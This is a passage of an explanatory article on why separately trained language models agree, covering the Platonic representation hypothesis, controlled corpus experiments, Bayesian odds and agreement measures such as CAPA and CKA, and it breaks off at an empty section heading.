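# Do AI models agree because of the world or because of their shared training data? The experiments that can tell

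## What could make independently trained models agree?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models separately, yet two models from rival companies often give the same answers, make the same mistakes and arrange concepts internally in similar ways. One possible explanation is world structure, meaning regularities of reality, including mathematics, that hold regardless of what text says about them. The other is shared training data, meaning documents, claims or habits of wording that occur in both models' training text.

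A question about a car wash shows why it is hard to tell whether models agree because of the world or because of their shared training data. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) identifies the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces replies in which Google's Gemini and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek give the same advice. In Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), 42 of the 53 models chose walking on a single try.

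Gemini and DeepSeek both answered "walk", but this agreement is weak evidence of anything because the question has only two options, so any two models that get it wrong must give the same answer. The shared justification is more informative. The failing models in Opper AI's test argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. That reasoning could come from the world, where people mostly do better to walk 50 metres. It could come from text, which presumably contains plenty of advice in favour of short walks and very little about needing to bring the car to a car wash. Or it could come from the way companies turn text predictors into helpful assistants.

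Ignorance is an unlikely cause. Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials with the bare question, but in 17 of 20 when the prompt made it write out the situation and the task first. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven models whose parameters anyone can download. They plotted each model's preference for walking against distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop. In all seven, the two curves had much the same shape, but the car-wash curve was lower. The models applied a rule about distance that works well for the coffee shop, with a correction for the car that was too small in six of the seven. A shared error can therefore come from a true regularity, so a wrong answer is not by itself evidence of shared text.

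### How a language model is made

Developers train a model on a body of text called a corpus, and they measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Common Corpus* (2025) puts the corpus of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 300 billion tokens and those of recent documented models at 14 to 36 trillion. It also reports that nearly all developers since GPT-3 have followed a standard method of processing web pages in bulk from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and adding digitised sources such as books.

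Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model begins as a network with billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers set at random. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over the whole corpus, training reduces the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. This formula doesn't distinguish true text from false, so the model is trained to predict popular falsehoods as well as facts. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on the same corpus with different seeds end with different parameters.

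Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For Gemini, Google (2026) reports that this stage uses examples of instructions, data for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and records of which answers people preferred. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion of post-training. The amount of data is a poor guide to its influence, though, because post-training acts directly on how the model answers a user.

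A model also has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gives July 2026 for Claude Opus 5.

### Agreement in answers, in errors and in representations

Researchers use "agreement" for three different observations, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

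Two models agree in their answers when they respond to the same prompt in the same way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe a line of iPhone cases, and both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our", a phrase that doesn't follow from any fact about phones. Similarity scores for whole responses are harder to interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that answers to one prompt already score 0.70 to 0.72 when they express quite different ideas, and Jiang and colleagues' averages between models range from 0.71 to 0.82.

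Two models can agree because both are right, and looking only at questions they both get wrong excludes those cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models from a public leaderboard of multiple-choice tests. When two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random picks among three wrong options. Part of that excess may come from the questions themselves, since some wrong options tempt everybody, including human test-takers.

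The remaining kind of agreement is between models' internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for an input, such as a word or a sentence. Comparing these numbers directly between models is pointless because even two runs of the same program on the same corpus give "cat" different lists, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. However, the relations between representations can stay the same. If $f(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, the inner product $K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$ measures how close a model places two inputs, and a table of these inner products for many pairs describes how the model arranges its inputs overall. Two models agree in their representations when their tables are alike, for instance when both place "dog" near "bark" and far from "molasses".

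This kind of agreement does not always occur with the other two. Two networks may give identical outputs on all their training data and still work differently inside.

### From the world to the model

A model trained only on text learns about the world only through what people have written. World structure and shared training data are therefore parts of one causal chain, which Ramidi and Scharp trace. Things occur together in the world, people experience them together, and people then write about them, so the words for those things appear near each other in text. Training gives words that appear together representations that are close together. Someone describing a hike will mention a mountain, a trail and a campsite within a few sentences, because hikers encounter all three on one trip. A model trained on enough such accounts will represent the three words close together, and so will a second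 model trained on other hikers' accounts.

Every link also distorts the information it passes on. People leave out what everyone knows, such as where the car is, and they write about things that never happened. They also record only what human senses and interests pick out. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of photographs, which capture light of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres because human eyes respond to that band. Even two corpora with no documents in common have passed through this human filter.

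Explaining a particular match between two models requires finding the most recent source they share. If both repeat a misquotation from one web page, that page is the source. If they learned from disjoint corpora, the source is further back, in claims that many people repeat or in the things those people were describing.

Rival companies' training corpora share some sources. European Union law requires providers to publish summaries of their training content, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the research lab AIAL, counts 80 of them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl, as does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but neither gives the share that comes from Common Crawl, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

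Models can also agree because developers build them in similar ways, which has little to do with the world or with what people wrote. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the common elements: the transformer (the network design behind most current language models), the goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping methods of post-training. Ramidi and Scharp compare the possible effect to a ZIP archive, which gives text, pictures and spreadsheets the same format whatever their contents. Kim and colleagues found signs of such an effect on a second leaderboard, with 349 models. Pairs of models there chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often, with other measured factors held equal. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of design, because models with the same base architecture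 may well share training data too.

Developers also train models on the output of other models. OpenAI reports using synthetic text from its own models and from third-party ones, and Anthropic lists data generated by other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes synthetic mathematics text in its intermediate training stage. Such text can pass one model's phrasing and errors on to the next. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They know of no publicly stated link between the two. The typical pair on that leaderboard matched on 60%, so a hidden common origin seems a likelier explanation than anything in the questions.

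A third possible explanation is that models agree because they are built the same way. If any transformer would learn the same arrangement of concepts from any reasonable collection of text, agreement between two transformers would not be evidence that they had found something in the world or that they had learned from the same text.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known form of the world-structure view comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when developers train them for different purposes and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed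 to recover what casts them. The paper reports that representations grow more similar as models become more capable, and it gives three reasons to expect this.

The first reason is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations. Many representations are good enough for telling dogs from cats, but fewer also work for captioning photographs, translating and doing arithmetic, so two networks that can do all of these have fewer ways to differ. The second reason is size. A small network may be unable to express the best representation, so two small networks can end up with different compromises, while two large ones can both reach the optimum. A large network could still fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and they hypothesize that this tendency strengthens with size.

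They add a proof for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each kind of data records every event by a one-to-one code, so that no information gets lost. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of its representations of $a$ and $b$ comes to equal, up to a constant,

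$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would have it. A one-to-one code only relabels the events and leaves these probabilities alone. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on text must therefore arrive at the same table of inner products. Real data break the assumption, as Huh and colleagues concede: no description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in the freedom of speech.

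The three reasons plausibly explain convergence, but it is less clear that they favour the world over the text, because they all mainly concern how well a network fits its training data. To connect that fit to reality, Huh and colleagues need the further premise that, as data grow, fitting the data and fitting reality become the same thing. If every corpus repeats a falsehood, many tasks and large capacity could just as well lead the models to agree on the falsehood. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) makes the related point that stronger models trained on the same data may merely be better at grasping its quirks. The appeal to simplicity has a different weakness, because it relies on a property of the networks and so explains agreement at least partly by their common construction. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference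 for human-like systems, and the advantage of designs that happen to suit the available chips, may be making models more alike.

### Two readings of the hypothesis

How much the hypothesis claims depends on what "a statistical model of reality" means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes a modest reading from a strong one. On the modest reading, different models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. On the strong reading, they recover the structure of reality itself, much as some philosophers hold that successful scientific theories approach the truth.

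Landau and Keren object to the strong reading by raising a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog. The same state also occurs whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and when a horse goes by on a dark evening. Correlation alone gives no reason to think that the state stands for dogs rather than for the light pattern or for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Similarity scores between models rest on the same kind of correlation. Finding the same pattern in a second model shows that the pattern is common, but not what it stands for. In a language model, it might stand for dogs or for the sentences people tend to write about dogs. Landau and Keren think the answer would have to come from what the rest of the model does with the state and whether the model succeeds at its tasks because of it. Models may still track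 the world, but on this argument similarity alone can't establish that they do.

Ramidi and Scharp argue against the strong reading using the example of dragons. In a model of English, "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and in a model of Portuguese its equivalent lies near "serpente" and "monstro". The two arrangements match even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained models share a common structure, but reject the claim that this structure captures reality at its most fundamental. They take no position on whether the structure is accurate or becoming more so.

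The modest reading can account for agreement about dragons, since storytellers are part of what generates a corpus. But people's misconceptions and stock phrases also help to generate a corpus, so two models could satisfy the modest reading even if every match between them came from repeated text. An explanation that competes with shared training data has to be stronger than the modest reading, though it can be weaker than the strong one. It has to say that the models agree on some particular matter because of the facts, and that they would still agree if other people had described those facts in other words.

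## What does each explanation predict, and why can released models not settle the matter?

If models agree because of the facts, they should still agree when trained on different documents. Researchers can test this by training models on other text, but they cannot change what released models were trained on.

### One agreement can have both causes

World structure and shared training data can both explain the same agreement, because the world shapes the text that models are trained on. Suppose two models both give the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres. If both learned the figure from the same encyclopedia article, shared training data explains the match. But the article gives that figure because surveyors measured the mountain, so world structure explains it too. Proof that two models were trained on the same page would therefore not make their shared answer false or arbitrary.

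However, Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality". If the mountain were lower but every document stayed the same, the models would stay the same too. Models can still do more than repeat sentences. A model can add two numbers that no document adds, and if two models both get the right sum, they agree because of arithmetic.

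Any agreement between models raises two separate questions. Would the models still agree if they had been trained on different documents about the same facts? And would their shared answer change if the facts, and what people wrote about them, were different? For Everest's height, the answer to both is probably yes, since a great many pages report it. For the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", which two rival models both produced, the answer to both is presumably no.

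Many cases will lie in between and have several causes. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edit training documents and then repeat part of a model's training to see what changes. They count a property of the text as a cause if altering it measurably changes the model's behaviour, even if it isn't the only cause.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's predictions for seven kinds of test. It includes shared model-building, the possibility that models match because developers build and train them in similar ways. The last column lists the explanations that a test can't tell apart because they predict the same result.

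| Test | World structure | Shared training data | Shared model-building | Same prediction (wasted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint corpora about the same facts | Agreement persists | Agreement falls | Agreement persists | World and model-building |
| Corpora in different languages | Agreement persists on facts that both groups of speakers describe | Agreement falls, except on claims that occur in both languages | Agreement persists | World and model-building |
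| A corpus with a consistent falsehood | Models agree on the truth, if the rest of the corpus supports it | Models repeat the falsehood about as often as the corpus does | Models agree on whichever answer is easier to learn | All three, if the test counts only agreement |
| An edited corpus for one of the models | Its answer survives if other documents reflect the same facts | Its answer changes with the documents | Its answer survives | World and model-building |
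| Outcomes after the training cutoff | Models agree where they are right, and their errors are mostly unrelated | Models share errors that past text suggests | Models share errors that come from similar training, such as excessive caution | Data and model-building |
| Questions with no correct answer | Little agreement | Agreement on what the text favours | Agreement on what post-training favours | Data and model-building |
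| Stronger models | Agreement grows | Agreement grows | Agreement grows if developers' methods become more alike | All three |

In every row, at least two explanations make the same prediction, so no single test can decide among all three. The last row is the least useful for choosing between the world and the text, because models that fit their data more closely can come to share popular mistakes as well as facts. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Researchers also dispute how far representations converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute much of the apparent growth in convergence to the way some measures respond to model size, while *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that their correction may have removed a real trend.

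The row on falsehoods becomes useful once the experimenter records which answer the models agree on. Krestnikov's larger models partly filtered out random errors in their training text, but they mostly failed to filter out errors that followed one consistent rule.

Agreement between models trained on disjoint corpora or different languages can be evidence against shared documents as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the world or the way the models are built. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found that models each trained on a single language arrange translated sentences in similar ways. This could be because the speakers of those languages live in the same world, or because a transformer ends up with much the same arrangement whatever world its text describes.

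For questions about the future and questions of taste, shared data and similar model-building explain agreement equally well. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) interprets a similar result as a common strategy of hedging towards base rates, meaning how often such events usually happen. Models could pick up that strategy from similar data or from similar training methods. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In the openly documented models that Parikh traced through post-training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example replies, caused the largest shift towards the common answers. Those examples are training data,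 but choosing to use them is part of how developers build a model, so even this finding fits both explanations.

### The ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would use models of identical design and vary two things separately: whether their corpora describe the same world, and whether they consist of the same documents. If $A$ stands for the measured agreement, two subtractions would then isolate the effects:

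$$\text{effect of the world}=A(\text{same world, different corpus})-A(\text{different world, different corpus})$$

$$\text{effect of shared documents}=A(\text{same world, same corpus})-A(\text{same world, different corpus})$$

If models still agree when both the world and the corpus differ, the agreement must come from something else, such as the models' shared design or features common to all the text.

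Synthetic text makes this kind of control possible. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a map of 5,075 real cities as its world and a corpus of answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two line segments between cities cross. The models see the answers and a code number for each city, but never the coordinates. Two models can therefore learn about the same map from entirely different kinds of question.

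*Double Trouble* (2026) makes a similarly controlled comparison using ordinary language. It compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language, once with the same English documents and once with different ones. A bilingual model might be trained on less English than the English-only model, or for longer, and either difference could change how much the two models agree. The study therefore repeats the comparison with equal amounts of English and again with equal numbers of training steps.

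| | Same corpus | Different corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Same world** | Two seeds on one corpus; *Double Trouble* with shared English documents; Krestnikov's repeated runs on a corpus with planted errors | *Double Trouble* with separate English documents; Zhou and colleagues' one-language models; Park's models with different kinds of question; Nadkarni and colleagues' original and edited documents |
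| **Different world** | No informative experiment is possible | None of these designs |

The bottom left cell is necessarily empty. A map and its mirror image have the same distances between cities, so a corpus that contains only distances fits both. Two models trained on that corpus will agree to the same degree whichever map is real, because their training text is the same in either case.

Training a model on a second, invented map and comparing it with one trained on the first map could fill the bottom right cell. Krestnikov comes close to this with ordinary text. One experiment replaced every "France" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", which gives a consistent description of a world that doesn't exist. But each training corpus was half altered and half original paragraphs, so no model learned from the altered world alone.

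This example also shows that editing a corpus can be hard to distinguish from changing the world. If someone altered every document about Everest in the same way, a model trained on them would be in the same position as one trained in a world where the mountain was different. Partial edits are easier to interpret because the untouched documents still reflect the facts, and the experimenter can see whether those documents are enough to preserve the answer.

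Released models fall somewhere between the two cells of the top row, because they learn about one world from corpora that overlap to an unknown degree. The studies of forecasts and of one-word answers also fall there, since they vary the question but not the corpora.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift belief between two hypotheses. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that a particular agreement comes mainly from the world, $D$ the hypothesis that it comes mainly from shared documents, and $A$ the observation that the models agree. Then

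$$\frac{P(W\mid A)}{P(D\mid A)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(A\mid W)}{P(A\mid D)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the observation. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher starts at even odds and learns that two released models agree. Both models were probably trained on much of the same web text about the same world, so agreement was likely either way, say 0.9 under both $W$ and $D$. The ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Adding more released models doesn't help. Nineteen models form 171 pairs, but if every pair has a ratio of 1, the odds are still even after all of them.

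Now suppose two models with disjoint corpora agree. The probability of this was 0.8 under $W$ and 0.3 under $D$, which is not zero because disjoint corpora can still repeat the same claims. The ratio is $0.8/0.3\approx2.7$, so the odds of $W$ move from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the models had disagreed, the ratio would have been $0.2/0.7\approx0.29$, and the probability of $W$ would have fallen to 22%.

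The size of the shift depends on how separate the corpora are. If one were mostly paraphrases of the other, the probability of agreement under $D$ might be 0.7, and the ratio would be only about 1.1.

Suppose shared model-building also predicts agreement with a probability of 0.8, and the researcher begins with a probability of one third for each of the three explanations. After the models agree, the world and model-building each have a probability of 42%, and shared documents have 16%. This result is evidence against shared documents, but it doesn't favour the world over model-building. To distinguish between those two, the researcher would need models of different worlds.

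### Why comparing released models fails

The training corpora of released models overlap, and companies keep most of their contents secret. So outside researchers can't select two commercial models with little text in common, or retrain one of them without a suspected page. Released models also differ in data, design and post-training at once.

This affects an otherwise striking result in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026). The study asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left or whether people use it for religion, for a total of 12,000 answers. The models tended to misjudge the same features in the same direction, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.85 to 0.98. On 172 questions, all four gave the same answer and it contradicted the answer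 key. In 137 of those cases, they credited a script with a feature that it lacks according to the key.

Chance alone would hardly produce so many joint errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use a baseline in which $K$ advisers each err independently with probability $q$, so all of them err together with probability $q^K$. The four models' error rates ran from 18.5% to 25.5%, and multiplying the four rates gives about five expected joint errors in 3,000 questions. Some questions are harder than others, which raises the expected number, but it is still reasonable to think the models' errors have some cause in common.

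Fukui argues that this cause lies in the web text all four companies use, because a bias common to four models can't come from any one company's choices. But Fukui chose four separate companies partly to make shared training data less likely, and the study doesn't measure how much their corpora overlap. It also doesn't test a model trained on a disjoint corpus, such as one without the suspected descriptions of minority scripts. The companies could also have made similar choices. Post-training, for example, might leave assistants too ready to answer yes, though that can't be the whole explanation, because all four models wrongly said no in 35 of the 172 cases.

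Some of the joint errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Fukui built the key partly with a language model and acknowledges that the religion question, which accounts for 75 of the 172 joint errors, is open to dispute. The key says that Manchu script is not used for religion, although people used it extensively to copy Buddhist sutras. When Fukui leaves this question out, 97 joint errors remain and the models' biases still correlate strongly. But the key also records Arabic script and hiragana as having no diacritics, although Arabic has optional vowel marks and hiragana has a pair of small strokes that turn "ka" into "ga". In such cases the models may agree because they are right. Shared web text remains a plausible explanation for much of the pattern, but this design can't establish it.

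The opposite inference runs into the same difficulty. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 released models, 25 for images and 19 for language, and concluded that they converge on a shared model of reality. The study looks at directions between representations. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are one model's representations of "dog" and "cat", and $b_i$ and $b_j$ are another's, it first rotates one model's whole set of representations to fit the other's as well as possible. It then computes

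$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j),$$

which is 1 when the step from cat to dog points the same way in both models and 0 when the two directions are unrelated. For concepts, the average was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between an image model and a language model.

Shang and colleagues say in an appendix that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale. Most of their language models draw on overlapping sources, including Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. They call models "independently trained" when the models differ in design, training goal and selection of data, even if they have some documents in common. They write that fully separating shared data from shared world structure "remains an open question".

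They offer three reasons to doubt that shared data explains everything. One is that image models and language models match to some extent despite having little training material directly in common. This is probably their best evidence, although people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about. The lower figure of 0.49 doesn't help to decide between the explanations, because pictures and text overlap less as training data and also convey different information about the world.

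They also point to pairs of models with very different training data. An image model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, scored 0.38 for agreement with a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. That is well above zero, but without measuring how much the two training sets overlap, it is hard to say how much agreement shared data would have produced.

Their remaining argument is that design alone can't produce the match, because untrained networks with the same designs score near zero. But design combined with training on almost any human text still could. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that design family predicted similarity better than company or data source did. It also leaves open whether shared data or something more general causes the convergence. The comparison with untrained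 networks also depends on the measure. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. By this measure, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612.

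## How is agreement measured, and how much is expected by chance?

Even untrained networks can get high similarity scores, so a high score alone is weak evidence that two models have something interesting in common. Researchers need to compare the score with a null, which is the agreement they would expect if the suspected cause were absent.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both are wrong on 4%, and if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same one a third of the time, which adds 1.3%. Their accuracy alone would therefore lead them to agree on about 65% of the questions.

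The chance level rises with accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, while for two models with 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. The usual correction takes the excess over chance and divides it by the largest excess possible. If the two models in the example agree on 75% of questions, the corrected score is

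$$\frac{0.75-0.653}{1-0.653}\approx 0.28,$$

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that the models always agree.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Another way to deal with accuracy is to drop every question that either model got right. This is the measure behind the 60% and 42% that Kim and colleagues report for their two leaderboards:

$$\text{agreement when both are wrong}=\frac{\text{questions on which both choose the same wrong option}}{\text{questions on which both are wrong}}.$$

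The naive chance level of one third applies only to questions with four options. Questions on the larger leaderboard have three to ten options, and more than 80% have ten. If $p_k$ is the share of questions with $k$ options, chance agreement is $\sum_k p_k/(k-1)$, which comes to 0.127. The 42% agreement on the larger leaderboard is therefore more than three times chance, while the 60% on the smaller one is less than twice chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on the larger leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on the smaller one.

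### CAPA

Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps all the questions and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Let $D$ be the set of questions, $n_x$ the number of options for question $x$, $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the two models' probabilities for option $o$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ the average probabilities they give to the correct option. Then

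$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{n_x-1},$$

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed term in CAPA is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected term is calculated the same way as the 65% above. If each model puts all its probability on one option, CAPA in that example equals the 0.28 already computed.

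CAPA improves on an older measure called error consistency, which records only whether each model was right or wrong, and so counts two models that choose different wrong options as agreeing. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, not just its top answer. Suppose that on a two-option question one model gives probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, although their probabilities are almost identical. A third model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer as the second but is far more confident. CAPA's formula gives an observed agreement of 0.50 between the first and second models and 0.51 between the second and third, whereas comparing top answers would give 0 and 1.

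CAPA and the rate at which two models agree when both models are wrong can still lead to different conclusions. The table shows two pairs of invented models that answer 1,000 four-option questions. All four models have 80% accuracy, and each pair agrees on 750 questions.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong, same option | Both wrong, different options | CAPA | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
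| Pair 1 | 675 | 250 | 75 | 0 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Pair 2 | 720 | 160 | 30 | 90 | 0.28 | 25% |

The models in Pair 1 always make the same mistake, which would suggest that their mistakes have a common source. The models in Pair 2 tend to fail on the same questions but choose the same wrong option less often than expected by chance. CAPA can't distinguish the two pairs because it combines failing on the same questions and giving the same wrong answer into one measure.

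Models may fail on the same questions just because some questions are hard. Suppose models always answer half of the questions correctly and have a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly, with independent errors on every question. Their accuracy is again 80%, but they agree on about 71% of the questions and their CAPA is 0.15. Agreement when both are wrong stays at one third, so it's the better measure if questions might vary in difficulty.

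### Tempting wrong answers

Both chance levels assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, which can be far from true for people. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examines students' answers to a physics test whose wrong options include known misconceptions about force and motion. On seven questions that few students got right, the misconception accounted for an average of 89% of the wrong answers in one cohort and 88% in another. Over all 36 questions with a documented misconception, the averages were 68% and 65%.

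*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compares answers from the LLaMA and Qwen model families with students' answers to 3,202 questions. When a model was wrong, it tended to choose the wrong option that students chose most often. This supports the suspicion that part of Kim and colleagues' 60% comes from the questions themselves.

The choice of summary statistic can also make wrong answers look more concentrated than they are. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, measures the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. It compares this share with 0.33, the value for an even spread, and finds that it exceeds 0.50 even in Amharic, where the models barely beat guessing. But random choices seldom split evenly, so the most popular option would average more than a third of the answers by chance. If five models are wrong and each picks one of three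 options at random, the most popular option receives 56% of their answers on average. The proper baseline depends on how many models got each question wrong, and it could be close to the share that *ADAGE* observed.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replace the even spread with a baseline for each question. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and had each model answer every question five times. To judge one pair, they set it aside and counted which wrong answers the other 36 models gave. If $b(a)$ of those models' wrong responses give answer $a$, and there are $B$ wrong responses altogether, two of them drawn at random match with probability

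$$h=\sum_a\frac{b(a)\,\bigl(b(a)-1\bigr)}{B\,(B-1)}.$$

If ten wrong responses split 8, 1 and 1, then $h=56/90\approx 0.62$, nearly twice the naive third.

With this baseline, some agreement remains. Tieman and Markou's corrected score averaged about 0.14 for both the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike in meaning and the pairs whose writing was least alike. The score covers every case in which at least one of the two models is wrong. Its null assumes that the models' failures are independent across questions, so questions that are hard for both models can account for part of the 0.14.

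This baseline can also remove agreement caused by shared training data. If all 38 models had learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the other 36 would give the same wrong answer as the pair under test, and the correction would subtract it. The method works well for finding pairs that are unusually alike, but it can hide a cause that affects every model. A baseline built from students' errors would have a milder version of this problem, because people write down their misconceptions and models train on that text.

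### Comparing representations

The common scores for representations compare how two models relate the same inputs to one another, since there is no right answer to correct for. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA for this purpose and showed that it can match corresponding layers (successive stages of processing) in networks trained from different random starting points.

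To compute the standard linear version, a researcher gives both models the same $n$ inputs and shifts each model's representations so that their average is zero. The inner products between all pairs of inputs then form an $n\times n$ table for each model, $K^A$ and $K^B$, and

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a model's representations or enlarging them all by the same factor doesn't change it.

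Neighbour overlap ignores distances and looks only at which inputs are closest. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the two models, then

$$\text{neighbour overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

A toy example shows how the two scores differ. Three invented models each represent a word by a single number, whereas real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

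| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| car | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| truck | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| ship | 22 | 23 | 22 |

In both model A and model B, "dog" and "wolf" are each other's nearest neighbours, as are "car" and "truck", and the nearest neighbour of "ship" is "truck", so their neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1. Their CKA is only 0.39, because A puts "ship" far from everything else, while B puts the three vehicles together, far from the animals.

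Models A and C show the reverse. C places "dog" next to "car" and "wolf" next to "truck", so only "ship" keeps its nearest neighbour and the overlap is 0.2. Yet their CKA is 0.98, because both models place four words close together and one far away, and the distant word dominates the calculation.

### The shuffled-pairing null

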